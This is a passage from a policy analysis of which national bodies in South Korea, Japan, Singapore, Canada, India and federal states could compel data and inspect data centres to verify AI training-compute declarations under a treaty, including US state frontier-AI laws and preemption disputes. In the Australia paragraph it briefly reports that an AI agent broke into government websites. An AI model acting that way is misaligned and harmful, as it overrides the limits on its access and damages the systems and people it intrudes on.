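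South Korea's ministry does have such powers under the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. The Act sets a computing threshold, requires companies to file safety results with the government and lets officials enter company offices. Japan, Singapore, Canada and India have no AI statute with any of these provisions. In South Korea, the ministry would therefore be the authority and the institute its technical adviser.

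Article 40 lets the ministry investigate when it suspects a breach of the rules on labelling AI output, on the safety of very large systems or on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, according to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Officials may visit the company, examine its business records and compel it to submit data. If they confirm a breach, they can order the company to stop.

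Asia Economy reported that the ministry added this article in November 2024, on the day a parliamentary subcommittee met to settle the bill. The ministry told lawmakers that it needed the power for problems such as deepfake crimes. They passed it without much discussion, and nobody seems to have had training runs in mind.

The threshold comes from Article 32 and the presidential decree that implements it. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) explains that a system must meet all three of the decree's conditions. The system's cumulative training compute must be at least 10²⁶ operations, it must use the most advanced technology, and there must be concern that it could seriously and widely affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Counting compute cumulatively would help a treaty authority, since a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting one long run into several short ones.

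According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), a company whose system meets the conditions must send the minister its risk management arrangements and the results of its work to identify, assess and reduce risks. This safety report does not have to include chips, dates or utilisation, although the company must have estimated its compute to know that it had to file.

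The data centre's owner may be outside the Act altogether. The Act applies to "AI business operators", which it divides into those that develop and provide AI systems and those that offer products or services using such systems. A firm that only rents out chips could argue that it does neither. The Act's general definition of an operator is broader, covering anyone doing business related to the AI industry, and the definition of AI technology in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes hardware.

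#### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$21,000. Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for it: ignoring an order from the ministry, failing to tell users about AI, and failing to appoint a representative in South Korea where the Act requires one. By that list, a company that never filed its safety results could be fined only if it then ignored an order to file them. Even if refusing an inspection is also an offence, the fine would be trivial for a frontier developer.

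The ministry is not yet collecting fines. It promised a grace period of at least a year, which could end in January 2027 at the earliest. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, says this period generally covers investigations as well as fines. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, which Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists as deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

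The Ministry of Science and ICT can defend this. The law was new, companies had little time to prepare, and the ministry promised them help and money to comply in its announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A treaty authority could make the same argument about declarations in its first year. But it could not postpone investigations, because other treaty members would expect an answer the first time they asked a question.

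Parliament amended the Act in December 2025, and the changes took effect in two stages, on 22 January and 21 July 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The changes the law firm describes promote the industry, for example by encouraging public bodies to buy AI products. In the contents of the amended Act, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the articles on safety, investigations and fines are in the same places as before. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry has also opened an early review of the whole Act. A government that wanted treaty powers could use that review to ask for them.

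#### A regulator that plans to invest

The ministry's independence is a harder problem than its fines, which Parliament could raise quickly. Most of the Act promotes the industry, and Article 25 lets the government financially support data centres. A trade body, the Korea Software Industry Association, runs the ministry's help desk for companies. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that South Korea "cannot afford to slow down" AI development, though he added that safety should keep pace, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026).

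The ministry also plans to finance a frontier model through a 4.7 trillion won (US$3.5 billion) project that would start in March 2027 and combine private money with state equity, according to *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. The ministry may choose the lead developer as early as February 2027, a few weeks after the grace period could end.

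This project could well cross the country's threshold. In October 2025 Nvidia said the ministry planned to deploy up to 50,000 Nvidia chips. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the test case and averaged 40 per cent of full speed, together they would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The ministry would then receive safety results from a company in which the state held shares, and would decide whether to investigate it. I doubt other treaty members would accept the ministry's assessment of that run.

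The president's office has the same problem. The Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, headed by President Lee Jae Myung, coordinates AI policy across ministries. But its new vice chairman, Ha Jung-woo, used to run an AI research centre at Naver Cloud, one of the country's main developers. At his first press conference, he promised to remove obstacles facing the industry, such as the approvals needed for data centres (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

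The best alternative to the ministry in South Korea is the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection authority. Promoting AI is not its job, and it has shown that it will act. In February 2025 it announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese app DeepSeek over privacy concerns, and its plans for that year included on-site inspections of AI services. Its powers concern personal data, so it could not ask about compute. Parliament could move the Article 40 power over large systems to the commission, or to a new office, and leave the grants with the ministry.

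### Singapore

In 2024 Singapore's government chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's institute. The centre works on testing methods, safer model design and ways to check AI-generated content. It has taken part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, including tests of how models behave in different languages. Its researchers could advise on a disputed declaration, but companies would not expect a university to give them orders.

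The regulator beside it is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a public body with its own statutes, which helped to fund the centre. The IMDA can demand information from the telecoms and media companies it licenses. It has preferred voluntary frameworks for AI, and added one for AI agents in January 2026. The IMDA has to develop the industry as well as regulate it, so it fails the nuclear rule that the two roles be kept separate.

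Other Singaporean laws apply more directly to computing hardware. A 2024 amendment to the Cybersecurity Act provides for regulating major cloud and data centre companies, including a duty to report serious incidents. The state can also search buildings quickly when it suspects a crime. In February 2025 police and customs officers searched 22 locations in a fraud investigation into false statements about who would use certain servers. A minister later said the servers might contain restricted Nvidia chips.

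Singapore Customs is therefore worth considering, particularly because it already serves as the chemical weapons authority. It knows how to trace a hardware shipment to its buyer. It has no experience with checking what the buyer then computes, but the university could supply that expertise.

### Canada

Canada opened its institute within the federal industry department in November 2024. Part of the institute's research goes through CIFAR, a research charity, and part through the National Research Council, a federal laboratory. The institute has no statutory powers.

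Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill introduced in 2022, would have let a minister order companies to hand over records or undergo an audit, with a new commissioner to help. The bill lapsed when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said Canada should put less weight on warnings and regulation. Even if the bill had passed, it would have needed an addition to serve a treaty, because it was designed around harmful uses of AI and did not require anyone to report a training run based on the amount of compute it used.

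Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner can summon witnesses and enter business premises. As an officer of Parliament, the commissioner does not answer to a minister and is more independent than any candidate in the other four countries. However, the commissioner's powers are for investigations into personal information, and the commissioner cannot fine a company that rejects the findings. An officer of Parliament would also be an awkward choice to speak for the government at a treaty organisation.

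The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission is a better model. It licenses nuclear sites, has inspectors with a right of entry, and administers Canada's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency while diplomats handle the politics. Its independence has limits too. In January 2008 the government dismissed its president, Linda Keen, in a dispute over the commission's decision to keep a medical isotope reactor shut for safety reasons. A Canadian AI authority could copy the commission's structure, but Parliament should make the authority's head harder to remove.

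### India

In January 2025 India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an institute made up of universities and other research bodies. It has no central laboratory, and its members work on separate projects under his ministry's IndiaAI Mission, such as detecting deepfakes and removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. A network like this can produce good research, but a treaty organisation needs a single office to contact.

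The ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 would add a coordinating group drawn from across government and an expert committee to advise it. They recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now. In February 2026 the government tightened its binding rules for online platforms, which must now label AI-generated content, but those rules do not cover AI training.

CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, is the stronger candidate, though it rarely features in discussions of AI safety. It belongs to the same ministry. Section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000 lets it demand information from service providers, companies and, by name, data centres. Anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to a year or fined up to 10 million rupees (a little over US$100,000).

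CERT-In has used this section to make data centres keep records. Under its directions of April 2022, data centres and cloud companies must record their customers' verified names and the dates and purpose of hire, and keep these records for five years. Companies must also keep system logs in India for 180 days. In the test case, logs from the first day of the 90-day run would survive for about three months after the run ended. These are security logs, so they might not show how heavily the chips were used. But CERT-In is the only candidate in the five countries that could already find out who had rented the hall.

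Its purpose is cybersecurity, so a company could object that a lawful training run is not a security incident. It also has no general right of entry, so inspectors would need either police help or a new law. Parliament could write such a law, since it has already given India's chemical weapons authority the power to direct other departments.

### The test case in Incheon and Inzai

Suppose the data centre is in Incheon, South Korea, and the treaty organisation sends its question to the science ministry. The ministry can compel answers only if it suspects a breach of the AI Basic Act. The training run is below 10²⁶ operations at either of the disputed utilisation figures, so the company had no duty to file. The ministry therefore has no breach to suspect and cannot compel an answer.

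Even with a bigger run, the ministry might not investigate in time. During the grace period it would generally leave the run alone, because nobody has died. After that, South Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice of a visit, and the authority has only five. Officials may skip the notice if they believe the company would destroy evidence. The draft decree also let the ministry decline to investigate a complaint made for "improper purposes", and a government that wanted to protect its developer might treat a rival state's question as such a complaint.

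The ministry would have to rely on voluntary cooperation. A Korean developer that hoped to win the frontier model contract would probably agree, but a foreign developer has less reason to. If the foreign company is large enough in South Korea, it must at least have a local representative, whom the ministry could contact.

If the data centre were in Inzai, a city east of Tokyo with many such facilities, the IPA's institute could telephone the developer but might not get an answer. METI could cite the duty to cooperate in the AI Promotion Act, but the company's lawyers would reply that the Act has no penalty and that the duty concerns Japanese policy measures. The data centre's owner could refuse to provide its logs on the same grounds. If both refused, the Japanese government could report to the treaty organisation only that it had requested the information.

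Under current law, South Korea and Japan might do equally well or badly, but Japan would have to change its law more. The South Korean government could lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ by decree, without a vote in the National Assembly. A short amendment could then let the ministry use Article 40 whenever the treaty organisation asked a question, shorten the notice period, and add data centre owners and international inspectors. Officials could then demand the figures on a Monday, enter the premises on Wednesday and have the institute's engineers read the logs by Thursday night. Japan would have to write these powers from scratch, under a law designed to avoid them.

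### What a host state needs

The national authority in a state that hosts data centres but has few frontier developers would spend little time on models. It would need to know which sites in the country could host a large training run, who rented them, and how many chips each tenant had and for how long.

These facts are useful because they come from someone other than the developer. Suppose an American company tells its own authority that it used 10,000 chips in Singapore for 90 days, but the Singaporean authority reports from the chip provider's records that the company rented 20,000. The treaty organisation can see that something is wrong before anyone has examined the model or argued about how heavily the chips were used.

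Large sites are hard to hide from a host government. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the cluster in the test case needs 30 megawatts and uses about 65 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. The electricity company knows about a customer of that size. Singapore's government knows earlier, because it rations new data centre capacity. In 2023 it chose four operators to share about 80 megawatts, less than three such clusters would need. It could require operators to report large tenants as a condition of the next allocation, and South Korea could attach the same condition to its support under Article 25.

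A data centre's tenants are harder to track than the building. The company that signs the lease may be a cloud provider that rents the chips to a second firm, which trains a model for a third. The landlord would truthfully name the cloud provider as its tenant. A host state's law therefore has to require each company in the chain to identify its own customer, and has to cover foreign firms that do business through the site. India's customer records are a start, but a cloud provider could give its "purpose" as just "cloud services".

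Host governments also worry about losing investment. They compete for data centres, and a developer that dislikes the paperwork can rent in another country. A treaty eases this worry if rival hosts have joined it and ask developers the same questions, but developers can still go to hosts outside the treaty.

Australia may soon show how a host state regulates companies based abroad. In November 2026 its government announced plans for a dedicated frontier AI regulator, with compulsory incident reports and independent evaluations for developers that want to do business there, according to 김. In September OpenAI had told the government that an AI agent had broken into government websites, and the government thought the company had disclosed too little. The plan has no criteria or dates yet. Its duties would fall on developers, so a compute treaty would require Australia to regulate data centre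 owners as well.

Secrecy law is less of an obstacle in a host state, because a list of tenants is less valuable to steal than a training method. Japan punishes officials who leak what they learn at work with up to one year in prison, and South Korea with up to two. The South Korean Act also treats some outsiders as public officials when courts apply penalties, which could help if the ministry hired private engineers. Singapore's Official Secrets Act covers government staff, but a university researcher might be bound only by contract. Canadian departments must refuse public requests for a company's trade secrets. India's Information Technology Act penalises officials who, without consent, pass on records obtained under the Act, and in 2023 the government exempted CERT-In from the freedom of information law.

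All five countries would also have to let officials send a company's figures to the international inspectorate. The table compares the strongest existing candidate in each.

| Candidate | Power to compel data | Power of entry | Independence | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: METI | For export controls only | For export controls only | Weak, as it subsidises developers | Prison for officials who leak |
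| South Korea: science ministry | On suspicion of a breach, but mostly suspended in 2026 | Same limits; data centre owners doubtful | Weak, as it plans state equity in a frontier project | Prison for officials who leak |
| Singapore: IMDA | For telecoms and media | For telecoms and media | Mixed, as it also develops the industry | Good for officials, weaker for university staff |
| Canada: industry department | None for AI | None for AI | Weak, as it promotes the industry | Trade secrets exempt from public requests |
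| India: CERT-In | Yes, including data centres, for cybersecurity | No general right | Mixed, as its ministry also funds AI | Penalty for passing on records |

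## Whether a treaty duty reaches states and provinces

Canada, India, the United States, Australia and Germany are federations. In a federation, the national government signs a treaty, but a state or province may control some of what the national authority needs, such as land, policing or electricity. In Quebec, for example, the provincial government decides which projects of five megawatts or more get power, so it would probably know about the 30-megawatt cluster in the test case before the federal government did.

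International law does not excuse a government whose provinces refuse to cooperate. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) forbids a state to cite its own law to justify breaking a treaty. A treaty also applies to a state's whole territory unless the parties agree otherwise. Some treaties relax these rules with a "federal clause". The World Heritage Convention has one, and where only the provinces can legislate, it requires the national government merely to recommend the treaty's provisions to them. If an AI treaty had such a clause, a developer could build its data centre in a province that had ignored the recommendation.

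### How five federations divide the power

In the leading American case, *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that if a treaty is valid, Congress may pass the laws needed to implement it, even on a subject it could not otherwise regulate. Congress had passed a law in 1913 to protect migratory birds, but two federal district courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then signed a treaty on the birds with Britain, which acted for Canada, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry out the treaty. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law, but the Court upheld the law.

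The question returned to the Supreme Court in *Bond v. United States* (2014), which concerned the law that Congress had passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on a friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob after learning that her husband had made the friend pregnant. The friend burned her thumb slightly, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law. All nine justices sided with Bond. Six reasoned that the law did not cover what she did, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to treat a local assault as a chemical weapons crime. They left *Missouri v. Holland* in place. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have held that a treaty cannot give Congress powers it otherwise lacks.

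An AI declaration duty would probably survive even if the Court adopted Scalia's view, because large training runs are part of a national market and Congress can regulate commerce between states without a treaty. *Bond* is more relevant to how Congress drafts the law. If Congress made it a crime to use chips "contrary to the treaty", without a compute threshold, a court might read the law narrowly to exclude small local cases.

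Congress cannot make state officials carry out a federal program, however. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local sheriffs check the backgrounds of gun buyers. The Court left open whether Congress may order states simply to hand over information.

Canada's rule is the least helpful to a treaty. In 1935 its Parliament passed laws on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages to carry out international labour conventions. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, struck them down in the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937. It held that Ottawa may sign treaties on any subject, but that signing one gives Parliament no new power to legislate. Working conditions were a provincial matter, so only the provinces could implement the conventions.

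The provinces also have power over property and most contracts, and could argue that this includes the leasing of data centres. To impose a declaration duty, Parliament would need to rely on a power of its own, such as its power over criminal law or matters of national concern. It could also bring large data centres under federal control by declaring them works "for the general advantage of Canada", as it did with nuclear facilities. This step would be legally strong, but a province that wanted the investment might resent it.

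In Australia, the national parliament has much more freedom. Tasmania planned a hydroelectric dam in a World Heritage area, and the federal parliament passed a law to stop it, relying partly on its constitutional power over "external affairs". In the *Tasmanian Dam* case of 1983, the High Court upheld the ban by four votes to three. Parliament may carry out a genuine treaty obligation on a subject that otherwise belongs to the states, provided the law is suited to that purpose. A duty to file the declarations the treaty requires would easily meet this test. If Parliament added questions unrelated to the treaty, it would have to rely on another power, such as its power over trading corporations.

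Article 253 of India's constitution lets Parliament legislate for the whole country to implement any treaty, even on subjects reserved for the states. Parliament relied on it for the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986, which followed a United Nations conference. Article 258 also lets Parliament impose duties on state officers, with compensation for the state's extra costs. Indian states run the police, so Parliament could use this power to require state police to help treaty inspectors enter a data centre, which the US Congress probably could not do under *Printz*.

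Germany relies more on negotiation. In 1957 its Federal Constitutional Court held that the federal government could not force Lower Saxony to follow the school provisions of a 1933 treaty with the Vatican, because schools are the responsibility of Germany's states, the Länder. Later that year the federal government and the Länder made the Lindau Agreement, under which the federal government seeks the Länder's consent before it commits Germany on matters that belong to them alone.

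An AI declaration duty is unlikely to need that consent, because it would mainly be economic regulation, and the federal parliament can legislate on that where EU law leaves room. But the Länder carry out most federal laws with their own officials. The federal parliament could avoid having sixteen state offices collect declarations by naming a federal body, as it did for chemical declarations and as the government's draft AI law would do with the Bundesnetzagentur. State police would still normally carry out any forced entry, so in Frankfurt this would fall to the police of Hesse.

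### What three American states collect

Congress could impose a declaration duty but has not, and three states have started to collect related information. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The dates, deadlines and penalties in the table come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

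| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; also the Attorney General for incidents |
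| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

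An Illinois registration names the developer, its owners, its addresses in the state and the people to contact. The state charges large developers fees to fund the system, and a treaty authority could do the same. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model.

In California and Illinois, large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These are the most unusual filings for a treaty's purposes, because the Chinese filing rules exempt such models and the EU's AI Act may not cover them. But the duties that Latham & Watkins lists do not include reporting a training run's chip count, dates or utilisation. An official could infer from a filing that the developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations on some model,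 but not how many more. The run in the test case would fall below that threshold.

Illinois' auditors could find out more, because from 2028 they must have access to everything reasonably necessary to judge whether a developer has complied with the law. The developer may require them to read sensitive papers on its premises without taking notes, but it must not tie their pay to the audit's result. If the state also required developers to declare their compute, the same auditors could check those declarations against the developers' logs. California also passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. A national authority short of engineers might borrow some from the auditors that states recognise.

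### Dividing the work with the states

The simplest arrangement is for a federal authority to take over everything, as the Commerce Department did with chemical companies' declarations. Developers would file once, under one secrecy law, and the treaty organisation would get one answer.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, partly works this way. Developers would register with the Commerce Department and report incidents to it. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident and internal-risk reports, and could sue developers that broke the rules. That would give the states a reason to support a federal system. For a treaty, though, Congress should probably not let the states receive compute declarations, because up to fifty more offices would then hold the secrets in them, and the federal Trade Secrets Act does not cover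 state employees.

Alternatively, states could collect declarations and forward them. California's law already lets the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. The state could add compute to its forms and forward the figures in the same way. Because the leading developers all do business in California, its forms could also cover runs in other states. However, the extra handover would take up some of the five days, and a Californian official could not easily question the owner of a data centre in Virginia.

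California could not deal with the treaty organisation directly, because the US Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers unless Congress consents. Courts can strike down even a state law that only collects information if it interferes with foreign policy. California once required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors make claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down this law because it conflicted with the president's agreements with Germany and other countries. A state that collected declarations for an AI treaty would therefore want Congress to authorise it first.

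States could also supply inspectors, and nuclear regulation is a precedent. Under a 1959 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has handed the regulation of many radioactive materials to about 40 states while keeping control of nuclear power plants. The amendment also lets the commission arrange joint inspections with states. Illinois regulates radioactive materials under an agreement with the commission, and the agency that administers the agreement will also receive the state's AI reports.

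A state inspector in Illinois could reach a local data centre on the day the treaty organisation's question arrived, count the machines and preserve the logs for federal engineers to read later. Under *Printz*, though, each state would have to agree to take part, and a governor courting data centre investment might refuse or delay sending inspectors. I think a federal authority should collect all the declarations and use state inspectors only for these physical checks, with its own staff available wherever a state declines.

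### The dispute over preemption

Congress could stop the states from collecting anything by overriding their laws with federal law (preemption). Its largest attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Butler is right that an executive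 order alone cannot do this, but political pressure can stop a state from passing a law. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable". The bill died in the state Senate, although its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but still let state attorneys general enforce the standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

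The sponsors dropped the three-year bar when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The new bill's bar is narrower but has no time limit. It would forbid states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the three state laws as the bar's targets.

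The Democrats' victories in November made a broad bar on state laws less likely. Trahan's rewrite of the bill proposes "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. She had not released its full text by the end of November. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

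Supporters of preemption argue that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines", as Obernolte and Trahan wrote in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warns that states may define AI products differently and that the cost of complying with every definition could drive smaller companies out of some states. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI.

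The case for uniformity is stronger for a treaty than for most AI rules. The treaty organisation needs one compute total for each run, and if California and New York counted operations differently, the United States could report two. Today's state frontier laws are already fairly uniform, however. They use the same thresholds, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that together they have created a de facto national standard. They also apply to the small businesses Schruers worries about only if those businesses train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

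Opponents reply that states acted because Congress had not. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to strike down other state measures. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the freeze would turn a minimum standard into "a federal ceiling". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Fiefia's objection that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But Fiefia also told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A treaty on large training runs would address such risks, so even a defender of state laws might accept a federal authority for it.

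### Ending state reports before federal ones begin

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the bar on state laws would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and developers would have a year to register. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, Illinois would already have had a register for two months, but the first federal registrations would not be due until March 2028.

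States could argue that their existing duties are not "new" and therefore survive, but the sponsors' summary makes that argument difficult. A developer could also stop filing while the courts decided.

States would immediately lose the names of the people to call, the quarterly summaries of internal risks and the incident reports, which cover some thefts of model weights. They do not collect compute totals now, but they would lose the chance to start. The bar covers disclosures about a model's training that relate to catastrophic risk, and a court would probably count a compute declaration as one. If Congress then failed to agree on a federal duty, nobody in the United States could require a developer to file a compute declaration under a law written for the purpose.

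States such as Illinois could still require firms that only rent out chips to report their largest customers, because the bar protects only companies that build, train or own AI models. A future national authority could compare those reports with developers' own figures.

Congress could avoid the gap by barring state reporting requirements only once the federal authority begins to receive reports. Illinois' law has a similar mechanism. The state agency can designate a federal law as substantially equivalent, and a developer that complies with the federal law then counts as complying with the state's. A developer could therefore satisfy Illinois' law by filing with the treaty's national authority. If a later president or Congress abolished the federal duty, the state's own requirements would apply again.
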